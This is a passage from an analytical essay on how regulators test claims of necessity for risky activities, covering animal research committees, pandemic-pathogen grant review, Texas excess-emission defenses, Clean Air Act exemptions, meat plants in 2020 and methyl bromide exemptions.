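Researchers also used more animals than their committees had approved. A committee in California approved a protocol for about 80 rabbits, and the researchers used 1,024. In North Carolina, a researcher with approval to induce diabetes in 10 rabbits used 46, and 21 of them died. Even if the committees had correctly judged how many animals the work required, their limits did little good because nobody enforced them.

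The inspectors could not reliably catch such cases. In the earlier audit, some chose protocols from lists the facilities supplied and trusted that the lists were complete. Two looked only at protocols for animals present on the day. The auditors visited 16 facilities and found that 13 had misreported how many animals they used. Three of the 13 had reported too many, but one in New York had reported three primates and left out 42 others. The 16 facilities were not typical, since the auditors had picked places with recent violations.

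APHIS also could not revoke a research facility's registration, and its inspectors could not interrupt an experiment. In the 2014 audit, its fines under the Act averaged 86% less than the legal maximum of $10,000 per violation, or about $1,400. That is a small sum for a university with millions of dollars in grants. In 2005, an APHIS official had told the auditors that violators treated settlements as a normal cost of business.

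APHIS judged the committees more favourably, concluding from its inspectors' reports that the committee rules were generally effective, had greatly improved the care of animals, and needed refining rather than an overhaul. That may well be right about cages, anaesthetics and veterinary visits, but the inspectors still listed the search for alternatives as a problem, and that is the part of the review that matters most for judging whether an experiment is necessary.

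### Whether a second committee agrees with the first

Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, tested whether different committees would make the same decision about the same protocol. They had a second committee review 150 real protocols, three from each of 50 American committees. The first and second committees' approval decisions were statistically unrelated. The opinion article *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research* quotes their finding that agreement did not exceed chance, even when the procedures were painful or fatal to the animals.

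Two committees can agree on most protocols by chance alone. Suppose one committee approves 98 protocols in 100, and another approves 60 of the same 100 by drawing lots. They will agree on about 60 of the 100. The figure of 98 is realistic. *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) reports that the committees in the study had approved 98% of their own protocols. With so few refusals to compare, the approval decisions alone show little about how reliable the committees are.

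The reviewers' ratings of the protocols are better evidence. They judged 61% of the protocols hard to understand, poorly designed, or unconvincing about the type and number of animals. Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, notes that the committees disagreed significantly on every aspect they rated except expected pain, the only one with detailed criteria.

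The first committees may have been too lenient with their colleagues, and the second may have been too strict because they would not have to face the researchers they turned down. Plous and Herzog acknowledged that the second reviews tended to be harsher, but found that this did not fully explain the results, according to a journal notice. As with doctors who own scanners, the comparison can't show which group was right, but it does show that a committee's approval is weak evidence of necessity, because another committee might well have decided differently.

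In 1989 Rebecca Dresser asked 32 American committees to review four invented protocols. As Varga recounts, they generally agreed that the researchers should do more to reduce pain and distress, but agreed less about whether the use of animals was justified. This suggests that justification is harder to judge. A Canadian study also found that committee members concentrated on reducing harm and paid less attention to whether the research was justified, although official policy stressed both.

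Committees are understandably better at reducing the harm an experiment does than at judging whether it is necessary. A veterinarian can suggest a different painkiller without questioning a colleague's research, but telling him that his experiment is unnecessary means telling him he shouldn't do it.

The committees' membership probably makes this harder. At 21 leading American research institutions, Hansen and colleagues found that animal researchers made up 67% of the average committee and chaired nearly all of them. People from outside the institution made up about 10%. Two of the three authors worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, which opposes animal experiments, but the numbers came from rosters the institutions had filed with the government. The study did not test whether committees with more outsiders decide differently.

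Committee members may be acting honestly. In one survey that Varga describes, 98% of respondents believed their committee advanced animal welfare. They may have been right, since a committee can improve the treatment of thousands of animals without ever finding an experiment unnecessary.

### Licensing by a public authority

European countries give the final decision to a public authority. In Britain, a body inside the institution considers the project first, but the researcher also needs a licence from the Home Office, a government ministry. Its inspectors assess the application. The ministry must not license a project if a workable method without animals would achieve the same result. It also weighs the likely harm to the animals against the likely benefit. European Union law has required a similar assessment since 2013.

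This harm–benefit assessment goes further than a necessity test. Even when an experiment is the only way to answer a question, a European authority can refuse it if the answer isn't worth the animals' suffering.

Authorities seldom refuse applications. Sweden's review committees are a useful comparison because, as Hansen and colleagues report, half their members must be laypeople from outside or experts in animal welfare. Varga describes a study of the committees' minutes from 1989 to 2000, which found that they approved the great majority of applications. They approved 18.1% only after changes, most of which made procedures less harmful to the animals. American committees also demand changes, so the Swedish figure doesn't prove that outsiders are stricter.

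Formal refusals are also rare in Britain. Inspectors comment on drafts, and applicants revise or withdraw proposals that are likely to fail. A low refusal rate is therefore as ambiguous here as it was for American wetland permits. Varga notes that some researchers deny there is any standard for how many proposals a committee should reject.

Other evidence also suggests that outside reviewers aren't always demanding. Another study in Varga's survey examined Swedish applications from 2002 to use genetically modified animals. Committees often approved the applications without enough information about the ethical issues, and the reasons for using such animals were often unclear. After Germany added animal welfare to its constitution, licensing authorities and committee members reported that their decisions had changed little or not at all.

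The European rules make researchers' predictions of harm easier to check. Researchers must classify a procedure's severity in advance and later report how severe it actually was for each animal. An authority can compare the two and take the result into account when judging the laboratory's next forecast. The rules provide a similar check on whether the research produced the promised benefits only when the authority orders a retrospective assessment, as it must for the most severe projects and those using primates.

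### Research that could make pathogens more dangerous

Some scientists study how a virus might become more contagious or more deadly, hoping to improve vaccines or recognize a threat early. An accident could infect people with no connection to the laboratory and in the worst case start a pandemic, but the institution would bear almost none of that harm.

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some of this research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a new framework for reviewing research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These are pathogens that someone has made more transmissible or virulent and that are likely to spread widely in people and cause serious disease.

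A proposal went first to a funding agency, usually part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where outside scientists judged its merit. Agency staff then decided whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a pathogen. If so, they referred the proposal to the department's review group, which included experts in science, safety, security and ethics. One of the group's eight criteria was that no equally effective and less risky method could answer the same question.

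That criterion is nearly the same as question 3 of the necessity test, and the group applied it before the work began. But by January 2023 the group had received only three projects, according to the Government Accountability Office.

The number of referrals can't show whether the staff were applying the definition correctly. Perhaps few projects met it, since it excluded surveillance and vaccine development. But the agency that wanted to fund the research also decided whether anyone else would review it, and the auditors found that the framework set no standard for "reasonably anticipated." A definition mattered in the same way in the English diesel case.

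### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

A grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit research organization in New York, shows how much can depend on that first decision. In 2014 the NIH began funding EcoHealth's study of coronaviruses in bats, and EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The example concerns how the NIH supervised the grant, not the origin of COVID-19.

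In May 2016 the NIH told EcoHealth that some of its planned work might fall under the funding pause. EcoHealth replied that the work did not, and the NIH agreed but added a condition to the grant. If a virus in the experiments grew more than ten times as much as the original strain, EcoHealth had to stop the work and notify the NIH immediately.

Correspondence released in 2021 showed that EcoHealth had proposed the substance of this condition in its reply. An agency can reasonably ask a researcher to suggest a limit, since she may know best which result would be alarming. But the agency should then check that the limit is right and that both sides will measure it the same way.

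In January 2023 the health department's inspector general reported that the NIH had given EcoHealth only limited guidance on how to comply. The NIH had also decided not to refer the research for departmental review under the 2017 framework, because it did not expect the work to produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen.

EcoHealth's progress report for the grant's fifth year was due in 2019, but the NIH did not receive it until August 2021 and only then concluded that an experiment had exceeded the limit. The inspector general criticized EcoHealth for the late report and the NIH for not following up for nearly two years. EcoHealth denied breaking the condition, saying that it had reported the relevant data in 2018 and that the NIH's online system had locked it out when it tried to submit the later report.

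Whichever account is right, the condition relied on the researchers to recognize the dangerous result and report it, and the agency had no other way of finding out. The health department suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024 and barred it from federal funding for five years in January 2025, long after a prompt report could have affected the experiment.

### The rules of 2024 and 2025

In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy that would replace the 2017 framework a year later. Researchers would first assess their own projects, and a committee at their institution would check the assessment before the funding agency considered it. The riskiest projects would still need department-level review.

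The policy also clarified the vague threshold. An outcome would count as reasonably anticipated if relevant experts would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". This covers results that a researcher thinks improbable and does not intend. But the researcher and her colleagues would still apply the definition first, and a project they wrongly left out might never reach anyone else.

On 5 May 2025, a day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The new version was to have more independent oversight, with audits and enforcement. Until then, agencies were to suspend federally funded work that the order called dangerous gain-of-function research. An institution that committed a violation could lose its federal life-science grants for up to five years, a far more serious penalty than a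 $1,400 fine.

Even this suspension relied on self-assessment at first. The NIH told grant holders to review their own projects and identify the dangerous ones by the end of June. The larger penalty gave them a stronger reason to be honest. The White House missed the order's September 2025 deadline for writing new rules, so the suspension continued past that date.

### Whether only specialists can judge

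Scientists who dislike outside review argue, with some reason, that only specialists can judge experiments on animals or dangerous pathogens. A layperson can't easily tell whether researchers could answer the same question with a cell culture instead of a rabbit, or with a safer virus. A reviewer who doesn't understand an experiment may forbid a useful one, or approve a dangerous one because the application is well written.

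But the specialist can come from outside the institution. In Plous and Herzog's study, second committees at other institutions reviewed the same protocols and often rated them lower than the home committees had. A funding agency could ask virologists with no connection to the laboratory to review its experiments, though in a small field it may struggle to find any who are neither collaborators nor rivals.

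A virologist may know best what an experiment would reveal, but an epidemiologist knows more about how an outbreak would spread, and a biosafety engineer knows more about how laboratories fail. In 2014 one group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group, called for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until someone had properly assessed the risks. Another, Scientists for Science, replied that such research could be done safely and was essential. Both groups included distinguished experts, so the government could not have decided which to believe by deferring to the experts.

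The argument from delay is stronger. The 2014 pause first applied to 21 projects, and the NIH later let 10 of them continue, including work on an animal model of MERS. Researchers on those 10 projects lost time because officials had defined the initial category too broadly. People could die because a vaccine was delayed, even if nobody can identify them.

Strict review can also push research into areas where review is looser. According to the opinion article on institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people, scientists often choose animal experiments because approval is much easier to get. If so, tightening one necessity test while leaving another loose may only change who bears the harm.

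These drawbacks are a reason to design review carefully and to require less of it for routine work. European Union law gives authorities 40 working days to decide on an animal project, and up to 15 more if it is complex. Regulators could set a similar deadline for pathogen research and exempt categories of low-risk work. For the few experiments that could start a pandemic, a delay of some weeks is worth accepting to get a reviewer from outside the institution, and most of these experiments are planned months or years ahead.

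## Emergencies and breakdowns: necessity claimed when there is no time to check

When a refinery loses power, its operator has only minutes to decide whether to burn off the gas in the pipes, which exposes the neighbours to smoke, or hold it in and risk an explosion. Nobody expects the operator to apply for permission first. A laboratory that plans to alter a virus, by contrast, can wait some weeks for an outside reviewer.

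In an emergency, a claim of necessity takes effect before anyone can review it. The operator also holds most of the evidence, since it owns the gauges, the maintenance records and the part that broke. A regulator can examine the claim later, but by then the smoke has dispersed, the operator has replaced the part, and the regulator has newer incidents to deal with.

Whether a risk is necessary also depends on when someone looks for alternatives. During a power cut, a refinery may have no safer alternative to burning off its gas, but a year earlier it could have bought a backup generator. Judging necessity only at the moment of crisis lets operators cause emergencies by neglect and then escape blame for them.

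### Pollution from breakdowns

American air permits limit how much a plant may emit. Excess emissions are releases above those limits when a plant starts up, shuts down or malfunctions. They can be large, partly because pollution controls need a steady high temperature to work. As Hurricane Laura approached in August 2020, Motiva's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, released 36,000 pounds of sulfur dioxide and other pollutants in one day, according to an analysis by the environmental news outlet Grist published in The Texas Tribune (2023).

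*Understanding Excess Emissions from Industrial Facilities* (Zirogiannis, Hollingsworth and Konisky, 2018) traces how the rules on excess emissions developed. In the 1970s many states excused these emissions automatically. The EPA told them in 1977 that they could not, but did little to enforce this. In the early 1980s it encouraged states to excuse only malfunctions that were clearly unavoidable. A scheduled shutdown did not qualify, because the operator could foresee it.

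In 1999 the EPA set terms on which states could offer plant operators an affirmative defense, an excuse that the operator has to prove. The defense could protect an operator from fines but not from a court order to fix the plant.

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) gives its investigators a checklist for such claims, *Air Emissions Event Review*. Among other things, the operator has to prove that:

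- a sudden, unavoidable breakdown beyond its control caused the release;
- it could not have foreseen and avoided the release, or prevented it through better maintenance or a technically feasible design;
- it acted promptly and kept the amount and duration of the release to a minimum;
- it documented its response in logs made at the time or other relevant evidence;
- the release was not part of a recurring pattern that points to poor design, operation or maintenance;
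- the release did not contribute to a breach of national air quality standards.

This is a strict necessity test, though it isn't called one. The second condition covers alternatives that existed long before the breakdown, such as the backup generator, and the third covers the amount of harm. The version of the Texas rule in EPA (2017) also puts the burden of proof on the operator.

The last condition is much harder to apply. An area's compliance with the ozone standard depends on each year's fourth-highest reading, averaged over three years (Hollingsworth, Konisky and Zirogiannis 2022, *Excess emissions*), so it may be impossible to tell whether one release changed whether the area complied. Since most claims succeed anyway, TCEQ presumably accepts less than proof on this point.

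### What the Texas records show

Texas makes operators report a sizeable release within 24 hours, gives them two weeks to file a final report, and publishes what they send. Nearly all the research is about Texas because no other state releases such detailed data as quickly, and nobody knows how typical Texas is.

Zirogiannis and colleagues found that plants emitted 123,823 excess tons of sulfur dioxide from 2004 to 2015, equal to 1.8% of what they emitted under their permits. For volatile organic compounds, which help form ozone, the figures were 104,202 tons and 7.5%. Among producers of natural gas liquids, excess sulfur dioxide came to 58% of routine emissions.

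Breakdowns are also routine. Hollingsworth, Konisky and Zirogiannis (2021), in *The health consequences of excess emissions*, counted more than 2,900 events in an average year at about 465 facilities, or roughly six per facility. Most were small, and the largest 5% released 78% of the pollution.

The same firms tend to have high excess emissions over time, which suggests that breakdowns are not simply bad luck. In their 2022 article, Hollingsworth and colleagues ranked firms by the ratio of excess to routine emissions. Those above the 95th percentile in 2006–2012 were, on average, at the 81st in 2013–2019, whereas luck alone would have put them near the 50th. In any given year, about 56% of firms reported no excess emissions. The ranking compared firms across industries, so some of the persistence may only reflect that refineries have more equipment that can fail than simpler plants do. Even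 so, a regulator who sees the same firms report excess emissions every year has good reason to look at their maintenance.

Hurricanes and lightning explain little of the total excess emissions, though they are the most sympathetic excuse. Zirogiannis and colleagues analyzed the explanations that operators filed and found that just over 10% of the text concerned weather. Grist used models to attribute at least 25 million pounds of excess emissions to extreme weather, around 2% of the roughly 1.1 billion pounds released since 2002. The rest was not necessarily avoidable, since equipment can also fail without warning in good weather. Bad weather also doesn't always fully excuse a failure. During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, storage tanks failed at nine facilities, and according to an advocacy group, Texas building standards for such equipment relied on rainfall estimates from 60 years earlier.

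Operators can also influence how an event appears in the record. In early 2022 a power cut led Valero's refinery in Houston to burn off chemicals for a couple of hours, but the company reported that the event lasted 15.5 hours. Many permits limit emissions per hour, so spreading the same emissions over a longer reported time lowers the rate. The Texas Tribune reported that, averaged over two hours, the emissions would have exceeded the refinery's limits for three pollutants. Valero did not respond to the newspaper's questions. An environmental lawyer told the newspaper that operators report routine pipeline maintenance as if it were an accident.

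The health damage is harder to measure. Zirogiannis and colleagues used a model of fine-particle pollution to estimate the cost at $148 million in 2015, which implies about 17 deaths. In their 2021 study, Hollingsworth and colleagues used death records instead. They compared months with more and less excess pollution in the same county and year, and left out months with major hurricanes because a storm can both kill people and shut down refineries. They concluded that excess emissions cause about 35 deaths a year among Texans over 65. The two estimates cover different pollutants and age groups, so they don't conflict. Neither separates the deaths that better maintenance would have prevented from unavoidable ones.

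### How often Texas rejects the excuse

Critics say that Texas hardly ever punishes these releases. The advocacy group Environmental Integrity Project counted penalties for *Texas Fails to Penalize 97 Percent of Illegal Air Pollution Releases*, while Grist counted the events that TCEQ had ruled "excessive". The state's own figures, in TCEQ's *Annual Enforcement Report FY 2025* (2025), are very different.

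| Period | Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2016 | Releases that led to a penalty | under 3% | Environmental Integrity Project |
| 2016–2022 | Events that TCEQ ruled excessive | under 1% | The Texas Tribune |
| From fiscal 2019 | Events that led to formal enforcement | 8% | The Texas Tribune |
| Fiscal 2025 | Investigations in which the operator's defense failed | 36% | TCEQ |

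The figures differ mainly because they measure different things. TCEQ completed 1,240 investigations in fiscal 2025 and accepted the defense in 796 of them. In the other 444 it issued a notice of violation or, for larger releases, a notice of enforcement. It ruled only 11 events excessive that year, a separate and more serious finding that obliges the operator to submit a plan for preventing similar events.

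So Texas does review claims afterward, and more than a third fail. By that measure, TCEQ is much stricter than the American animal research committees that approved 98% of their own protocols. It has also become better organized, with a single office reviewing incidents from the whole state since September 2022.

But the share of investigations in which the defense succeeded rose from 60% to 64% in a year. TCEQ attributes the rise partly to its new guidance, which led companies to give more detailed answers. Honest operators may be explaining themselves better, or operators in general may have learned which answers TCEQ accepts. TCEQ also changed its criteria in fiscal 2025 so that more incidents could receive the milder notice.

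A reviewer can only examine what operators report. One company audited itself and found 28 events it had never reported. They came to 9.6 million pounds, almost a sixth of everything reported in Texas that year.

In 2020 the EPA argued that removing exemptions would not reduce excess emissions, because the events that cause them are often unavoidable. Hollingsworth and colleagues reply that no study has measured how enforcement affects the number of events. They cite research on water pollution that found plants keep their normal discharges below the limit to leave room for accidents. Air polluters could probably do something similar, but nobody has worked out what it would cost.

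### What the courts have allowed

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in the Toledo airport case, has ruled on these excuses repeatedly and has not always reached the same result.

In 2008 the D.C. Circuit held that the EPA could not suspend emission limits during startups, shutdowns and malfunctions. Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Reaffirms the Affirmative Defense for Emergency Events* explains that the court read the Clean Air Act as requiring continuous limits. In 2014 the court struck down a defense that restricted when judges could impose civil penalties in citizens' lawsuits. The EPA then told 36 states in 2015 to remove their exemptions and defenses. It put that order on hold in 2017, withdrew it for Texas in 2020, and reinstated the general policy in 2021.

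In 2024 the court cancelled most of the 2015 order by two votes to one, according to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Largely Vacates EPA State Implementation Plan Call* (2024). It distinguished complete defenses, which free the operator from all liability, from those that only limit what a judge can do about a violation. In 2023 the EPA had removed a complete defense for emergencies from federal operating permits. The court restored it on 5 September 2025, relying on the same distinction. Bloomberg Government's *DC Circuit Reverses EPA Removal of Sudden Emission Protections* (2025) quotes the court calling it a "thirty-year-old affirmative defense".

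The distinction makes legal sense, because the power to set penalties belongs to the courts and an agency can't take it away. But it has an odd practical result, which is that an excuse that removes all liability is now legally more secure than one that only spares the operator a fine. The National Law Review notes that the court answered the 2008 objection by saying the emission limit remains in force even when an operator has a complete defense to breaking it. That does little for the people downwind, and it makes the quality of the state's review more important, since a plant that satisfies the reviewer isn't liable.

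### Exemptions by email

In March 2025 the EPA invited companies to request exemptions from limits on toxic air pollutants, such as those that cause cancer. EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information* (2025) gave an email address for requests and a deadline of 31 March. Under section 112(i)(4) of the Act, the president may exempt a plant for up to two years, but only if no technology for meeting the standard is available and the exemption serves national security. He may extend the exemption for up to two more years at a time.

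No president had used this power in the 55 years since Congress created it. President Trump used it seven times in 2025, according to NRDC's *A Free Pass to Polluters*. EDF, another environmental group, counted more than 160 exempted plants in *Trump EPA Political Appointees Scrambled to Offer Free Pass to Pollute*. A later tally, The Standing's *Trump exempts 180+ facilities from Clean Air Act air-toxics rules*, covers 38 states and Puerto Rico.

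The test is demanding because both conditions have to hold, but plants apparently had to provide little evidence that they met it. The Standing cites a May 2026 ProPublica investigation, which found that plants qualified by sending an email, without a rigorous application, and that the EPA's air-quality experts had no meaningful role. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) also saw no sign that anyone had reviewed whether each plant could meet the standards. Both groups of critics are hostile to the policy, but the EPA's own invitation supports their claim that the process was informal.

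Trump gave reasons in his proclamations. He argued that relief for iron ore processing plants in Minnesota and Michigan was necessary to sustain the country's steel capacity, as Law360's *Trump Air Emissions Carveouts Cloud The Regulatory Picture* (2025) reports. That may be a fair argument about national security, but it doesn't show whether anyone sells the equipment. The EPA's engineers had already considered which controls were achievable when they wrote the standards, and the exemptions bypassed their work.

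Companies were asking for relief from standards that the EPA had already published, so officials could have taken some months to examine each plant. The administration instead acted quickly, using a power designed for urgent needs, although this was not an emergency in the way that a power cut is.

Ten environmental groups asked a court to cancel exemptions for 50 chemical plants and refineries, the second such challenge, according to E&E News' *Greens challenge EPA air pollution passes*. Bloomberg Law reported that the Center for Biological Diversity also sued to learn which companies had asked for relief. The EPA had not disclosed all of them, so outsiders could not check every claim of necessity.

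The Act lets the president exempt a plant if he determines that the two conditions hold. As with "it considers" in the trade treaty, the central legal question is how much of that determination a court can review. A court could divide the test much as the WTO panel did in the Russian case, deferring to the president on national security but requiring evidence that the technology is unavailable.

### Meat plants in spring 2020

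The meat industry faced a real emergency, but people dispute how much it excused. In April 2020 COVID-19 spread quickly through American slaughterhouses, where people worked close together indoors. Smithfield closed a large pork plant in South Dakota on 12 April, and its chief executive warned that such closures were endangering the country's meat supply. Two weeks later the chairman of Tyson Foods said in full-page newspaper advertisements that the food supply chain was breaking.

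On 28 April President Trump signed an order under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The order gave the agriculture secretary authority to keep meat plants running under federal health guidance. It did not ban closures outright, but it put the companies in a stronger position against local health officials who wanted to close plants.

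The warnings had a basis in fact. By the end of April, American plants were slaughtering roughly 40% fewer cattle and pigs than a year earlier. Many had been running at or above their normal capacity before the pandemic, so when one closed, the others could not make up for the lost production. Some supermarkets ran short of meat, and beef prices rose 6.6% between March and April.

Two years later, a Democratic-controlled House subcommittee on the pandemic concluded that the companies' claims of a looming shortage had been flimsy or false. Its staff pointed to continuing pork exports, meat in cold storage, and messages in which people in the industry doubted the warnings. They also found that Tyson's lawyers had drafted a version of the order before the president signed his own. The industry's trade association replied that the subcommittee had relied on hindsight, used evidence selectively,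 and ignored what companies did to protect workers in the first weeks of an unprecedented emergency.

Both sides have a point, because they were answering different questions. Shoppers did face shortages of particular cuts for some weeks. That is much less serious than a country running out of food, which is the only one of the two that would justify much risk to people's lives. The companies' public warnings made it easy to confuse them.

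Livestock plants may have caused a very large number of infections. *Livestock plants and COVID-19 transmission* (Taylor, Boulos and Almond, 2020) compared American counties with and without the plants, adjusting for other factors that made some populations more vulnerable. According to a summary by Columbia SIPA, the public affairs school where two of the researchers worked, the plants were associated with 236,000 to 310,000 cases (6–8% of the country's total) and 4,300 to 5,200 deaths (3–4%) by 21 July 2020.

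These are associations, and counties with slaughterhouses may also have had more crowded housing, which the comparison might not fully capture. Companies and health officials tested many plant workers, which would raise the count of known cases but affect the death count much less. The estimate also includes infections from before the order of 28 April, so it does not measure the order's effect.

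Scimex's *Slaughterhouses are coronavirus hotspots* reports that Taylor and colleagues also found that closing plants was followed by fewer cases than keeping them open. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies tended to close plants when outbreaks were at their worst, and some of those outbreaks would have subsided anyway.

A later study, described in UC Davis' *Meatpacking Plants Increased COVID-19 Cases in US Counties*, found that cases at first rose faster in counties with meat plants, but that infection rates per person later matched those elsewhere. Its lead author, Tina Saitone, partly credited the plants' protective measures. If she is right, running the plants with more protection was a less risky alternative to running them as before. Companies couldn't have taken all these measures in early April, when masks and tests were scarce. But they never needed to keep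 every working practice they had in February to supply meat, and a reviewer in late April could have asked which ones they had changed.

### Rules that suit an emergency

An emergency is a good reason to let someone act without approval, but only until a reviewer can be found, so the permission should expire. In the meat case, an order could have lapsed after two weeks unless the companies reported their stocks and exports and listed the protections they had added. Permission could expire in the same way when the claim of necessity rests on a competitor's deadline, as some AI developers' claims do.

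The length of the permission has to fit the emergency. Two years is far longer than anyone needs to find out whether a filter is on the market. Renewal also needs a stricter test than the first grant, or the expiry date is a formality. A company that asks for two more years should have to show what it did with the first two, for example with records of its orders for the missing equipment.

The person who makes the decision should also record the reasons at the time. An operator who explains the decision later knows which explanations regulators accept, and may sincerely remember the event that way. The record can be short, as long as it names the danger, the alternatives considered and the reason for rejecting them. Nobody should have to write it while fighting a fire, and the 24 hours that Texas allows for a first report seems about right. The operator should attach the raw instrument readings.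 A reviewer with minute-by-minute data from Valero's flare could have seen whether the event lasted two hours or fifteen.

Later review should start automatically, without waiting for a neighbour to complain. If Texas's environmental regulator, TCEQ, closely examined the largest 5% of events, about 145 a year, it would cover nearly four-fifths of the pollution. It could check a random sample of the rest.

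Reviewers can also learn a lot from repeated breakdowns without knowing much about the machinery. Suppose a well-maintained compressor breaks down through bad luck once every ten years on average. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance of three or more in a single year is about 1 in 6,500. An operator who reports a third breakdown within a year may still be unlucky, but it is fair to require him to prove that poor maintenance was not the cause.

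The best objection to reviewing emergency decisions afterwards is that fear of the review could make people hesitate. An operator who expects a fine for burning off gas may hold it in too long, and an explosion would be far worse than the smoke. So a regulator should be lenient about decisions made during the crisis and strict about those made before it. The operator was right to burn off the gas, but his employer can still owe a penalty for going ten years without buying a generator.

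## What happens to necessity claims when an outside body examines them

A strawberry grower who wants to fumigate next year's fields can apply for permission long before she needs the fumigant, so a reviewer has time to check her claim. There is no time for such a check when a refinery loses power. International experts have reviewed claims of necessity for a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, and EU officials have reviewed them for chemicals that cause cancer. Maine has begun reviewing them for PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals used in many consumer goods. In all three cases, users' stated needs can be compared, at least roughly, with what the reviewers allowed.

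### Methyl bromide and the ozone layer

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that growers inject about two feet into the soil to kill pests before planting. They cover the soil with plastic, but according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*, 50 to 95% of the gas eventually reaches the atmosphere. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005. The main exceptions were quarantine treatments and uses that the treaty's members accepted as critical.

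The members had agreed in 1997 that a use is "critical" only if losing the gas would cause "a significant market disruption" and the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative that suits the crop and is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, a country may produce or import the gas only if users have taken all feasible steps to use less, existing stocks can't supply enough, and there is a proper effort to develop substitutes. The last condition goes beyond an ordinary necessity test because it obliges the claimant to keep looking for an alternative that doesn't exist yet.

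American growers submit their claims to the EPA, which selects those that meet the criteria. The State Department sends those claims to the treaty's secretariat, and a committee of experts reviews them and recommends an amount. The member countries then decide. A round can take three years.

The committee is part of the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) explains how the committee works. That year the committee had 18 members from 15 countries, none of them from Canada, the only country with a request. Members declare their interests and have to reach a consensus.

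The committee starts from standard presumptions about how much gas a careful user needs. Suppose a country asks for 39.2 tonnes to treat 100 hectares of strawberries with nearly pure methyl bromide at a traditional rate. The committee presumes that growers can mix the gas with chloropicrin, another fumigant, and seal the soil with a less permeable film. At the committee's maximum rate for controlling disease in strawberries, 12.5 tonnes would be enough. The country can keep a higher figure by showing, for example, that its laws forbid the film. The committee can therefore cut a claim by two-thirds without disputing that the grower needs the gas. This corresponds to question 4 of the necessity test.

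### What the United States asked for and got

Unlike the wetland permit records, the methyl bromide records can show how much a claim shrank under review, because countries have to state each one in tonnes. The table combines TEAP's figures for American requests with the EPA's figures for gas that companies had stored since before 2005.

| Year | Requested (tonnes) | Approved (tonnes) | Share approved | Old stocks at start of year (tonnes) |
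|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,754 | 9,553 | 89% | 12,994 |
| 2006 | 9,386 | 8,082 | 86% | 9,974 |
| 2007 | 7,418 | 6,749 | 91% | 7,941 |
| 2008 | 6,415 | 5,356 | 83% | 6,458 |
| 2009 | 4,958 | 4,262 | 86% | 4,271 |
| 2010 | 3,299 | 3,235 | 98% | 3,064 |
| 2011 | 2,388 | 2,055 | 86% | 1,803 |
| 2012 | 1,188 | 994 | 84% | 1,249 |
| 2013 | 692 | 562 | 81% | 627 |
| 2014 | 442 | 442 | 100% | 357 |
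| 2015 | 377 | 377 | 100% | 158 |
| 2016 | 235 | 235 | 100% | – |
| 2017 | 3 | 0 | 0% | – |

Over the whole period, the members approved 88% of what the United States requested, but its requests fell by 98% between 2005 and 2016. Most of the reduction therefore came from the United States asking for less each year rather than from reviewers refusing its requests.

The EPA rejected some American claims before the international committee saw them. For 2016 it turned down growers of Florida tomatoes, Michigan peppers, California almonds and many other crops, as well as golf course superintendents, because it found that each of them had a feasible alternative (Federal Register, 2015). It put forward only California strawberries and dry-cured pork, and the members approved both in full. The 100% in the table for that year leaves out the claims the EPA had rejected, so it isn't evidence of leniency.

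The EPA had good reason to be selective. It had to defend each claim before foreign experts, who used the last approved amount as the baseline for the next request. The treaty's members had also agreed that countries should avoid increasing their use.

### The gas already in storage

The condition about existing stocks was much weaker in practice. American companies began each year from 2005 to 2008 with more methyl bromide in storage than the United States had requested for that year. They still produced or imported 7,613 tonnes of new gas for critical uses in 2005.

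There were reasons not to count all of the stored gas. It belonged to private distributors, whom the EPA could not force to sell, and some of it was far from the growers who needed it. TEAP accepts that an efficient market needs some reserve. And the companies could use the gas only once, so it would have replaced less than two years of new production at the 2005 rate.

But the members let each country decide how much of its stock was "available". Although the system was built for outside review, the United States was in effect certifying its own compliance with this condition. The EPA counted none of the US stock as available for 2013 and 5% of it for 2016.

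The stocks also make it harder to tell what growers did as the exemptions shrank. Before the EPA tightened the product's label rules in 2015, a grower without an exemption could apparently still use gas from before 2005. TEAP therefore warns that a fall in exemptions is not direct evidence that growers adopted alternatives. Only 158 tonnes of the old gas remained by the end of 2014, so growers could not have relied on it for much longer.

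The growers who stayed in the system changed their methods. California's strawberry growers were moving to chloropicrin, and the EPA said they needed more time to finish. In 2014 companies produced or imported 442 tonnes of the gas for critical uses but sold only 356, so about a fifth of what the United States had called critical went unsold. That doesn't show that the forecast was dishonest, and the EPA subtracted the unsold gas from the 2016 allowance.

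Canada made the last request, for a single grower of young strawberry plants on Prince Edward Island. The island's government feared for the groundwater and would not let him use chloropicrin on its own, although it allowed a methyl bromide mixture that was one-third chloropicrin. Annual well tests since 2015 had detected neither chemical. The grower found he could raise the plants indoors without soil, and Canada said its request for 2.85 tonnes in 2025 would be its last. The claim of necessity had lasted 20 years, partly because the island's government had ruled out the obvious substitute.

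### Hazardous chemicals in the European Union

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, bans the most hazardous listed substances after a set date unless the European Commission authorises a use. The applicant must submit an analysis of alternatives. The European Chemicals Agency invites comments from the public. Two expert committees, one on risk and one on economics, give opinions. The Commission decides after the member states have voted.

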